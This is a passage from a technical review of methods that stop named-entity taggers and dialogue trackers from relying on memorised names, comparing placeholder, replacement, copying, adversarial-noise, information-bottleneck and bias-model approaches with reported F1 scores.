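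1. In training, the tagger learns from the original requests and from copies in which each value has a chance, for example 75%, of becoming a placeholder.
2. When a new request arrives, the system looks for listed values. For each match it makes one version with a placeholder and one without, in case the match is wrong.
3. The tagger labels each version. Wherever it marks a value of a difficult type, such as a message, the system inserts a placeholder. It can extend the placeholder over neighbouring words if the tagger is unsure of their labels.
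4. The system repeats the third step until the tagger's confidence stops rising, then uses the labels from the most confident version.

In "tell Sam the film starts at nine", for instance, the tagger might at first mark only "film starts" as the message. The placeholder could then grow to cover the whole message. The measure of confidence for a request of n words is

$$\text{Score}=\frac{n}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}E_t}$$

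where E<sub>t</sub> is the entropy of the tagger's probabilities for word t. Entropy is near zero when one label has almost all the probability and high when several labels are about equally likely.

Ray and colleagues tested the method on 1,191 requests for Facebook, where 60% of the slot values are message texts. On one split of the data, F1 for message texts rose from 85.2 to 91.3, while F1 for the other slots fell from 96.8 to 95.4. They describe the scores for the other slots as similar, but the 1.4-point drop may be a real decline on values that were already easy. Message texts vary widely, so their F1 is a fair but inexact guide to performance on new values. It is inexact because the researchers divided the values by slot, not by whether they occurred in training.

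They also compared the method with simple list matching. On SNIPS, which covers music, weather and restaurants, F1 was 90.6 with ordinary training, 92.6 with list matching and 93.2 with the full method. On the Facebook data, the scores averaged over five splits were 84.5, 85.7 and 89.2. List matching accounted for about three-quarters of the gain on SNIPS but only about a quarter on the Facebook data, where few messages would be on any list.

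### Replacing names with others of the same type

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Generator*, tested replacement on three Chinese datasets with only 100 to 500 training examples. They took the new names from the same examples, so a diagnosis from one medical record might replace a diagnosis in another. They then kept an altered example only if a tagger trained on the original data labelled the new name correctly. These are some of the F1 scores, which give credit for partly correct boundaries:

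| Dataset | Tagger | 100 examples | With replacement | 500 examples | With replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNER (clinical records) | LSTM | 43.8 | 55.6 | 64.0 | 70.5 |
| IDiag (scanned health records) | LSTM | 55.3 | 62.1 | 70.9 | 74.8 |
| IDiag (scanned health records) | BERT | 58.3 | 67.9 | 74.9 | 78.8 |
| CLUENER (ten general types) | LSTM | 7.8 | 11.3 | 25.4 | 29.1 |
| CLUENER (ten general types) | BERT | 30.2 | 34.8 | 53.3 | 57.1 |

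For BERT on CNER, replacement added 0.4 points with 100 examples but 11 points with 200. The published scores for 400 and 500 examples are identical to those for IDiag, probably by mistake.

Zeng and colleagues do not score seen and unseen names separately, so the gains could come from either group. They did measure how much the taggers relied on names, by hiding either the names or the context in the test data and comparing the losses:

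$$\text{RI}=(\text{loss of F1 without names})-(\text{loss of F1 without context})$$

For BERT on CNER without replacement, the losses were 0.71 and 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the index was 0.50. Training with replaced names raised the index in most cases, which means the taggers came to rely more on names relative to the context. Zeng and colleagues see this as an improvement because they conclude that names are the more reliable cue and that replacement removed some misleading links between contexts and labels. But it also means that replacement did not generally shift these taggers towards using the context.

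The gradient argument can explain the greater reliance on names. Replacing names with others of the same type puts each name into more contexts but never changes its label, so the name becomes an even more consistent cue. One of the study's examples also suggests reliance on names. "Fraser Island" replaced "Mount Rainier National Park" in a training sentence, and the retrained tagger then recognised Governors Island and Ellis Island in a test sentence. The simplest explanation is that it had learned that names ending in "Island" are sights, which is a useful pattern in names but not better use of context.

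The filter may add to the effect. It rejected "Kiyomizu Temple" in the same sentence, which mentions canyons and wild flowers. Zeng and colleagues regard this as removing an implausible example. But the filter tests only whether the tagger recognises the new name, so it can also discard the unfamiliar names from which the tagger would have learned most.

Replacement is more likely to help in slot filling. A new city name in a flight request does not show whether the city is the origin or the destination, whereas a new person's name in a news story usually still looks like a person's name. Results from earlier sections are consistent with this. Training on dialogues with varied values recovered at least 60% of what the trackers of Soltau and colleagues had lost on new values, while swapping organisation names did not improve the 2026 privacy tagger. Soltau and colleagues also took their values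 from outside the training data, which Zeng and colleagues did not.

### Copying values from the conversation

A tracker can also avoid some memorised answers by copying. Older trackers chose each value from a stored list and could not output anything else. TripPy, which is based on BERT, instead marks where the value starts and ends in the user's words. For each slot, every word i gets two scores,

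$$\alpha_i=w_{\text{start}}\cdot r_i+b_{\text{start}},\qquad \beta_i=w_{\text{end}}\cdot r_i+b_{\text{end}}$$

where r<sub>i</sub> is BERT's vector for the word and the other terms are learned. The value runs from the word with the highest α to the word with the highest β. Marking words in the current turn gave a joint goal accuracy of 42.6% on MultiWOZ. Also copying values from the system's last message and from other slots, as TripPy-R does, raised it to 49.2%, and access to earlier turns raised it to 52.6%.

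A tracker that copies its values can't output "Cambridge" unless someone has mentioned it. But it can still be biased towards values that were common in training, because r<sub>i</sub> encodes the word itself as well as its context. If Cambridge is the destination in half of the training requests, training can raise its α wherever it occurs. In "a train from Cambridge to Dublin", the tracker might then copy Cambridge as the destination. The slot gate, which decides whether there is anything to copy, can have the same bias.

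TripPy's results suggest that familiarity still matters. Its recall was about the same for unseen values as for other rare ones, but much higher for values with around 50 training examples. Many of the unseen values were times of day, which are easy to recognise from their format. In the test with invented values, most slots kept their accuracy and the train slots lost the most, but the later comparison with TripPy-R showed that joint goal accuracy fell by 15 points.

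Balaraman and Magnini (2019), in *A Robust Data-Driven Approach for Dialogue State Tracking of Unseen Slot Values*, combined copying with a list of candidate values that developers can extend without retraining. Their LSTM-based tracker gives each candidate v the probability

$$p(v)=\sigma\big(\psi_{\text{value}}(v)+\psi_{\text{copy}}(v)\big)$$

The copy score depends on how much attention the tracker gives to the candidate's words in the input. The value score depends on how well the candidate's vector matches the input as a whole. Because the tracker adds the two, a familiar value with a high value score can outscore a new value that the user mentioned.

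They trained the tracker on DSTC2, the collection of restaurant searches, and tested it on DSTC3, a related collection about tourist information with 27 new values. The table gives accuracy for three slots:

| Tracker and test values | Area | Food | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying tracker, DSTC2 (all familiar) | 91.0% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
| Copying tracker, DSTC3 (new values only) | 68.5% | 77.9% | 85.0% |
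| Delexicalising network with rules, DSTC3 (new values only) | 85.3% | 82.3% | 92.3% |

The older delexicalising network was better at new values in all three slots. But it needs a hand-made list of the ways people express each value, and developers have to extend it for every new value. The copying tracker's lower scores on new values may also reflect other differences between the collections, and the price column is based on a single new value.

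### Names and sentences written by language models

Language models can supply more varied training data than a list of existing names. *Enhancing NER Performance in Low-Resource Pakistani Languages using Cross-Lingual Data Augmentation* (2025) describes prompting LLaMA 3 to replace the names in Urdu sentences with new ones of the same type. However, according to *Named Entity Recognition in COVID-19 tweets with Entity Knowledge Augmentation* (2025), an earlier method of this kind often produced vague or unsuitable names when the types were narrow.

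Other researchers start from a list of real names and have a language model write sentences around them. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2024) did this for NER on speech in *I've Heard of You!*. GPT-3.5 wrote a sentence for one or two names at a time, and a speech generator turned it into audio. The researchers then discarded recordings that a speech recogniser transcribed badly. Adding the remaining recordings to training data from another domain raised F1 from 11.9 to 31.6 in English and from 27.9 to 60.8 in Chinese.

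Yu and colleagues report a greater improvement for unseen names, but they count a name as unseen if it is missing from the original training data. Their Chinese list contains 98.7% of the names in the test set, so nearly all of the "unseen" names could occur in the new recordings. The method is a good way to teach a tagger names that its developers have already listed, but the result does not show that the tagger can recognise names missing from both the original data and the new recordings. In an English experiment, using all the listed names instead of a quarter of them raised recall from 63.7% to 70.4% and hardly changed precision. The additional names may explain this gain, but the tagger was also trained on more recordings.

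Dao et al. (2025) found in *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Named Entity Recognition* that training on sentences written around example names improved BERT-based taggers for biomedical text, particularly when there was little other training data. Pierre et al. (2026) mostly kept the disease names and had a language model rewrite the sentences in the style of different personas. This also improved disease recognition, though by amounts that varied between datasets. Few of the names were new, so the varied wording seems to have helped. But repeating the same names in more sentences could also make a tagger rely on them more, as may have happened with replacement, and an overall score would not show this.

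*SynCABEL* (2026) gives separate results for seen and unseen concepts in entity linking, a related task in which a model matches each mention to an entry in a medical database. Training Llama-3-8B on additional sentences written by a language model improved its accuracy on concepts missing from the human-annotated data by 9.4 points on SPACCC, a collection of Spanish clinical cases, and by 9.9 points on QUAERO-EMEA, a collection of French texts about medicines. Accuracy on seen concepts did not fall. The model was still right on only 30.2% of the unseen concepts in SPACCC, compared with 83.0% of the seen ones.

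## Trials of changes to the training objective

A tagger's training objective, or loss, is the quantity that training minimises. Usually it measures only how far the tagger's probabilities are from the correct tags, so recalling a name can lower the loss as much as working out the name's type from the sentence. Three methods from 2021 and 2022 change the loss so that relying on the name lowers it less.

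### Noise that points to the wrong type

Ghaddar and colleagues made names less reliable by adding noise to the vectors that represent them. They describe this as adversarial training, which normally has a min-max objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)$$

Here x is the input, y the correct tags, θ the model's weights, and δ a change to the input no larger than ε. The inner part finds the change that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss with that change applied.

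Their own method works differently, because it minimises two losses that pull against each other. It applies to names with three ordinary words before or after them. In "The delegation arrived in Lima on Monday", training might pick "person" as a wrong type for Lima. It then adds a learned noise vector for the switch from place to person:

$$\tilde{x}_i=x_i+e_{\text{place}\to\text{person}}$$

CoNLL-2003 has four types, so there are 12 possible switches and 12 vectors. The model also gets a second output layer, which predicts the wrong tags. The two losses are

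$$L_{\text{true}}(\theta)=\sum_i \mathrm{CE}(f_i,y_i),\qquad L_{\text{noisy}}(\theta')=\sum_{i:\,y'_i\ne y_i}\mathrm{CE}(f'_i,y'_i)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, −log of the probability that an output gives to its target tag. The first loss trains the ordinary output f to match the true tags y, and the second trains the other output f′ to match the wrong tags y′. The first loss changes only the tagger's own weights θ, so the tagger learns to label Lima a place despite the noise. The second changes only θ′, the noise vectors and the second output layer, so the noise becomes better at making Lima look like a person. As the name becomes less reliable, using the context "arrived in" reduces the tagger's loss more.

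The vector for "place to person" occurs only when the true type is place, so a tagger could learn to infer the true type from the noise itself. Noise vectors that depended only on the wrong type would prevent this.

Ghaddar and colleagues compared the noise with two simpler methods. One adds copies of training sentences with a name masked. The other freezes the lower half of BERT during fine-tuning, to protect what it learned about context in pretraining. They used SpanBERT, a variant that learned to fill in whole hidden phrases. These are the F1 scores of the large model on the ordinary test sets and on NRB, the Wikipedia sentences with misleading names:

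| Training | CoNLL-2003 | NRB | OntoNotes | NRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8 | 75.6 | 89.9 | 75.4 |
| Masking | 92.9 | 82.9 | 89.8 | 77.3 |
| Freezing | 92.7 | 83.1 | 89.9 | 79.8 |
| Masking and freezing | 92.8 | 85.5 | 89.9 | 80.6 |
| Noise | 92.7 | 86.1 | 90.1 | 85.8 |
| All three | 92.8 | 89.7 | 89.9 | 88.8 |

Together, the three methods removed more than half of the errors on NRB without significantly changing performance on the ordinary test sets. They used no information from NRB. The researchers set the one adjustable number, the probability of adding noise to a name, to 0.8 using the ordinary development data.

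Freezing raised the NRB score by 7.5 points after training on CoNLL-2003, even though it gives the model no new information and reduces the computation needed for training. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning had weakened an ability BERT already had. Noise and masking together also helped a BiLSTM-CRF with ELMo vectors, raising its NRB score by 14 points, from 31.7 to 45.7, compared with 12 points for BERT-large. But the BiLSTM-CRF still scored far below BERT with ordinary training, and it lost 1.4 points on the control sentences.

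In seven other languages, the three methods together raised the scores of fine-tuned BERT models on translated versions of NRB by 3 to 10 points. Scores on the ordinary test sets fell in all seven languages, by 0.6 to 1.5 points. Ghaddar and colleagues call these losses statistically insignificant, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all seven scores would fall only once in 128 times. The methods therefore probably lower ordinary test scores slightly outside English.

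### A limit on what the model keeps

Wang, Dou and colleagues (2022), in *MINER*, start from the information bottleneck, a general principle for learning representations. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{IB}}=-I(Z;Y)+\beta\,I(Z;X)$$

X is the input, Y the label and Z the model's internal representation. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards the model for keeping information about the label, the second penalises it for keeping information about the input, and β sets the size of the penalty.

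Suppose a dataset has 1,024 equally common names and four equally common types. Recording which name occurred takes 10 bits, but recording its type takes only 2. The other 8 bits add to the penalty without helping to predict the label, so training should push the model to discard them.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons why compression helps little in NER. It also discards some useful information, and the loss cannot separate cues that will still work on new names from those that will not.

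The second problem is serious because the bottleneck limits what a representation contains, but not how the model computes it. For example, a lookup table that maps every training name to its type has memorised every name, yet its output contains only the 2 bits that the label requires. No representation that predicts the label could have a lower loss.

MINER therefore trains on pairs of sentences. It takes a training sentence such as "Berlin is wonderful in the winter" and replaces the name with another of the same type from the training data, for instance Iceland. Call the sentences x₁ and x₂, and the representations of their names z₁ and z₂. Since z₁ depends only on x₁, the information in it divides into two parts:

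$$I(x_1;z_1)=\underbrace{I(z_1;x_2)}_{\text{shared}}+\underbrace{I(x_1;z_1\mid x_2)}_{\text{specific to Berlin}}$$

The shared part covers the context and whatever the two names have in common as place names. MINER tries to increase the shared part and reduce the specific part. Both are hard to compute, so it works with bounds on them:

$$I(z_1;x_2)\ge I(z_1;z_2),\qquad I(x_1;z_1\mid x_2)\le D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(z_1|x_1)\,\|\,p(z_2|x_2)\big)$$

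The first bound holds because the model computes z₂ from x₂ alone, so z₂ cannot contain more information about z₁ than x₂ does. In the second bound, D<sub>KL</sub> measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The representations have distributions because the model computes a mean and a spread for each name, then randomly draws 50 numbers. If Berlin and Iceland lead to the same distribution, z₁ contains nothing specific to Berlin.

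These bounds lead to the two added terms and the full loss:

$$L_{\text{gi}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[g(z_1,z_2)-\log\sum_{z'}e^{g(z_1,z')}\Big],\qquad L_{\text{si}}=\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{JS}}\big(p(z_1|x_1)\,\|\,p(z_2|x_2)\big)\big]$$

$$L=L_{\text{base}}+\gamma L_{\text{gi}}+\beta L_{\text{si}}$$

L<sub>base</sub> is the ordinary loss for predicting types. In L<sub>gi</sub>, g is a learned measure of similarity and z′ represents names in other sentences, so the term falls when z₁ is more similar to its partner than to the others. L<sub>si</sub> falls when replacing the name leaves the representation unchanged. L<sub>si</sub> uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of D<sub>KL</sub> that can be much smaller, so the proof of the bound does not strictly cover it. The weights γ and β set how much each term counts.

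The lookup table would also satisfy L<sub>si</sub>, because it turns both Berlin and Iceland into "place". It would do badly on L<sub>gi</sub>, which requires the model to distinguish this place from places in other sentences. The paired sentences share mainly their context, so L<sub>gi</sub> is the term that trains the model to retain that context.

Wang and colleagues added these terms to SpanNER, a BERT-large model that classifies whole phrases instead of tagging individual words. The table gives F1 scores on their five test sets. The last two are versions of CoNLL-2003, the first with misspelled names and the second with names that do not occur in training.

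| Test set | Names with unseen words | SpanNER | With plain bottleneck | With replaced names | MINER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNUT-2017 | 100% | 51.8 | 51.6 | 52.3 | 54.5 |
| JNLPBA (biomedical) | 77% | 73.8 | 73.4 | 75.9 | 77.0 |
| TwitterNER | 62% | 71.6 | 71.2 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| CoNLL-2003, misspelled | 71% | 81.8 | 83.5 | 81.7 | 87.1 |
| CoNLL-2003, new names | 96% | 64.4 | 70.1 | 69.6 | 78.0 |

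The plain bottleneck slightly lowered scores on the three unaltered test sets but added almost 6 points on CoNLL-2003 with new names, so the claim that it brings little improvement is too general.

The fairest comparison for MINER is with the model trained on the same kind of replaced sentences but with the ordinary loss. MINER scores 1 to 2 points higher than that model on the unaltered test sets and 5 to 8 points higher on the altered ones.

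The two terms worked best together. On TwitterNER, F1 was 73.3 or 73.8 with one term and 75.3 with both. On JNLPBA, it was 74.2 or 75.2 with one and 77.0 with both. On these two test sets, neither term alone clearly did better than ordinary training on replaced sentences. Both weights also had to be small, because F1 fell when they were too large. The best values differed between datasets.

Later work has achieved much of MINER's gain with simpler methods. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Out-of-Entity Errors in Named Entity Recognition*, gave SpanNER one more input, the average of all the word vectors in the sentence. This change alone raised F1 to 53.2 on WNUT-2017, 77.5 on JNLPBA and 74.5 on TwitterNER. Their full method also trains the sentence vector to resemble a true statement such as "Milan is a location entity" more than a false one such as "Milan is a person entity".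 It scored 58.3, 82.7 and 78.0 on the same test sets, and 83.5 on CoNLL-2003 with new names.

Jiang and colleagues report scores for MINER on the five standard test sets that are identical to the original ones, so these scores do not count as a replication. They did run MINER on new splits of TwitterNER with different shares of unseen words. The F1 of every model they tested, including MINER and their own, fell as that share rose.

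### Word counts that absorb the easy examples

Kim and Kang reduce what a tagger learns from words whose tag is easy to guess. Their method, which other researchers had developed for tasks such as visual question answering, combines the tagger with a "bias model" that consists only of word counts. For a word w and a tag k, the bias model's probability is

$$b_k(w)=\frac{\text{occurrences of } w \text{ in training with tag } k}{\text{all occurrences of } w \text{ in training}}$$

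The method multiplies this by the tagger's own probability p<sub>k</sub>, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and computes the usual loss from the combined probability of the correct tag y:

$$\hat{p}_k=\frac{p_k\,b_k}{\sum_j p_j\,b_j},\qquad L=-\log\hat{p}_y$$

Training changes the tagger but not the counts. Afterwards the tagger works alone, using only p.

Take a word that begins a disease name in 90% of its training occurrences, continues one in 5% and lies outside names in 5%. Suppose the tagger has learned nothing yet and gives each of the three tags a probability of one third. The size of the training update to the correct tag's score is proportional to 1 minus that tag's probability:

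| Correct tag | Ordinary loss | With the bias model |
|---|---|---|
| B- (the usual case) | 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 | 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 |
| I- (an exception) | 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 |

After the change, the usual case has about a seventh of its former effect, while the exception has 1.4 times its former effect. One such exception is the second word of "acute encephalopathy", which BioBERT had mislabelled.

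The same arithmetic predicts a side effect when the context adds nothing to what the word shows. The combined probabilities should then be 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, which the counts already supply, so the tagger can leave its own at one third each. When the counts are removed after training, the tagger has learned nothing about that word. Kim and Kang made the bias model's probabilities slightly more even in most of their runs, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

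These are the changes in percentage points, with recall for the three groups of mentions that Kim and Kang use:

| Dataset | Model | Memorisable | Synonyms | New concepts | Precision, all | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease | BioBERT | −1.3 | +0.6 | +2.0 | −1.7 | −1.1 |
| NCBI-Disease | BERT | −1.9 | +1.0 | +2.5 | −1.8 | −1.1 |
| BC5CDR diseases | BioBERT | −0.9 | +2.2 | +1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
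| BC5CDR diseases | BERT | −1.6 | +2.2 | +1.3 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| BC5CDR chemicals | BioBERT | −0.7 | +0.7 | +1.2 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| BC5CDR chemicals | BERT | −0.4 | +1.3 | +2.8 | −2.5 | −0.9 |

Recall on synonyms and new concepts rose in all 12 cases, but the gains were small. NCBI-Disease has only 81 mentions of new concepts, so a gain of 2 points there amounts to fewer than two mentions. Precision fell in every row, so some of the extra recall may come from marking more phrases as names.

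Kim and Kang examined 100 cases that BioBERT got right with the ordinary loss and wrong with the new one, and found 23 abnormal predictions. In 15, the model marked something that is not a noun phrase, such as "Loss of". In five it left out a typical word such as "syndrome", and in three it included a comma or a bracket. The way the new loss is calculated explains these errors well. For example, a comma is nearly always outside a name, so the bias model already predicts that label and the tagger hardly learns it.

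The method also helped with rare disease names, though unevenly. BioBERT's recall on "precocious puberty" rose from 71.1% to 90.0%, but its recall on COVID-19 rose only from 45.7% to 47.3%. Replacing ten abbreviations in the training data with invented names of similar form had raised recall on COVID-19 to 56.6%. All the names except COVID-19 were ones that BioBERT had missed in a database description, so a retrained model would probably do better on some of them by chance.

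*Regularization for Long Named Entity Recognition* (Jeong and Kang, 2021) applied the same method to more models and found smaller effects. With BioBERT on NCBI-Disease, recall rose by 0.3 points on synonyms and 0.6 on new concepts, and F1 fell by 0.2. With SciBERT, a model pretrained on scientific papers, recall on unseen species names fell by 1.2 points. Jaewoo Kang co-wrote both studies, so this is not an independent replication.

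They see two weaknesses in the method. It ignores how rare names are (NCBI-Disease has 15 words outside names for every word inside one), and it has no counts for words that never occur in training. Their version, RegLER, uses pieces of words, so that counts for "Late" can help with the unseen word "Latent". It also replaces the plain share of each tag with a measure that allows for how common the tag is:

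$$\text{PMI}(s,k)=\log\frac{P(s,k)}{P(s)\,P(k)}$$

P(s, k) is the probability that a piece s occurs with tag k, and the denominator is what that probability would be if s and k were unrelated. RegLER also weakens the bias model's influence on longer names. With BioBERT on NCBI-Disease, recall rose from 80.8% to 83.6% on synonyms and from 83.5% to 86.5% on new concepts, and F1 rose from 88.3 to 89.0. The original method's loss of F1 therefore seems avoidable.

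### Whether the gains carry over

None of the three original studies used another's hard test set. NRB has misleading names in informative contexts, while most of the names in MINER's test sets are merely new, so a method could help with one kind of name and not the other.

Ma and colleagues provide the best evidence on this question. They ran MINER on CoNLL-2003 and ACE2005, including their test sets with new and ambiguous names, and compared it with their own remedy, which adds sentences with an informative context and replaces an easily recognised name in them with a difficult one. These are the F1 scores with BERT-base:

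| Training | CoNLL-2003: ordinary | New names | Ambiguous names | ACE2005: ordinary | New names | Ambiguous names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.2 | 70.9 | 44.5 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 44.8 |
| MINER | 91.0 | 76.9 | 50.0 | 87.4 | 79.2 | 45.5 |
| Difficult names | 90.6 | 77.1 | 48.9 | 87.1 | 82.3 | 50.0 |
| MINER and difficult names | 90.7 | 79.9 | 53.4 | 87.0 | 80.8 | 49.9 |

On CoNLL-2003, MINER improved results on ambiguous names as well as new ones. On ACE2005 it made almost no difference, though with RoBERTa-large it added 1.9 points on new names and 0.6 on ambiguous ones. The comparison is imperfect because MINER assigns types to whole phrases, while the ordinary model tags single words. Two of the researchers also worked on MINER, though this gives them no obvious reason to report a weak result.

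MINER slightly lowered the overall F1 score on the ordinary CoNLL-2003 data. If it had improved F1 by 6 points on the unseen half of the mentions, as it did on the altered version, the overall score should have risen by roughly 3 points, unless seen names lost just as much. Most of the gain is therefore probably specific to names swapped into a sentence, which is also how MINER makes its training pairs. Results on WNUT-2017 show that real new names can benefit too, but by less than 3 points.

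*E-NER* (2023) describes another change to the loss. Much like Kim and Kang's method, it gives less weight to examples on which the model is already certain, and it uses no replaced names. Added to SpanNER, it scored 75.6 on TwitterNER, about the same as MINER's 75.3, but on CoNLL-2003 with new names it scored 69.7, against MINER's 78.0. Again, MINER's lead appeared only where the test resembled its training. *E-NER* also reports small gains on the ordinary test sets, from 91.9 to 92.1 on CoNLL-2003 and from 87.8 to 88.4 on OntoNotes.

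The only other check on the noise method's NRB results is the CoNLL-2003 test set with names shuffled regardless of type. Noise, masking and freezing together raised BERT-large's score there from 25.5 to 38.6, about the same gain in points as on NRB, so the improvement is not limited to the Wikipedia sentences. But on both tests a model scores higher by overruling a misleading name, and the unchanged score on the ordinary test set gives no sign that the method helps with names that are merely new.

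The methods also differ in how much extra work they require. Kim and Kang's method needs only a table of word counts, but it lowers overall F1. The noise method adds a few vectors and an output layer that the finished tagger does not need. MINER needs a second version of the training sentences and two weights tuned for each dataset. It also has to score every phrase of up to four words, or 74 phrases in a 20-word sentence. For someone fine-tuning a BERT model, the obvious first step is to freeze its lower half.

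### The same idea in other tasks

There seem to be no replications of these three methods on NER from 2025 or 2026, although the problem persists. Sarkar and colleagues still found a large gap between seen and unseen names in models fine-tuned in 2026. Pham and colleagues suggest that reliance on the form of names is one reason large language models miss people's names.

The information bottleneck has meanwhile reappeared in relation extraction (deciding how two names are connected). Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), in *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, apply it to the names alone and leave the other words unchanged. For the vector x of each word in a name, the model computes a mean μ and a spread σ, draws a random vector z from that distribution, and mixes the two equally:

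$$x'=0.5\,x+0.5\,z,\qquad L=L_{\text{CE}}+\alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

L<sub>CE</sub> is the ordinary loss for choosing the relation. The second term pulls every name's distribution towards the same standard distribution, which carries no information about the name. α balances the two losses. Because the penalty applies only to the names, it does not compress the context as the plain bottleneck does.

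The changed training objective raised the F1 of LUKE-Large, a model pretrained on text with marked names, from 63.8 to 66.5 on the news dataset TACRED when the test names were replaced. On the original names, F1 fell from 71.1 to 70.4. On the biomedical dataset BioRED, F1 rose from 51.8 to 58.7 with replaced names and from 56.9 to 61.2 with the original names. Masking the names entirely did much worse, with an F1 of 63.6 on the original TACRED names.

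The bottleneck's advantage over an earlier method depends on the model. *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* (2023) describes the earlier method, which replaces a name's vector with a central point among the vectors of similar names. On replaced names, the bottleneck scored 1 to 5 points higher than this method with LUKE-Large, but the two were about equal with RoBERTa-Large.

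Mensah and colleagues also interpret a large spread as a sign that the model knows little about a name and is relying on context, but their own figures cast some doubt on this. The replacement names should have been less familiar to the model than the originals, yet on a financial dataset, 13.2% of the examples with replaced names fell in the group with the smallest spread, compared with 4.6% of those with the original names.

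They acknowledge that the method does not extend easily to large language models. Users of a closed model cannot change its loss, so *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* instead changes the prompt for GPT-3.5, replacing the name with a placeholder and its definition. This lowered a measure of memory-based answers by up to 17.6 points in relation extraction. Developers who have a model's weights can add a bottleneck after training, as *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) does to make a language model less likely to reproduce passages from books. That experiment concerns word-for-word copying, and a model that no longer reproduces a novel's text may still label its characters from memory.
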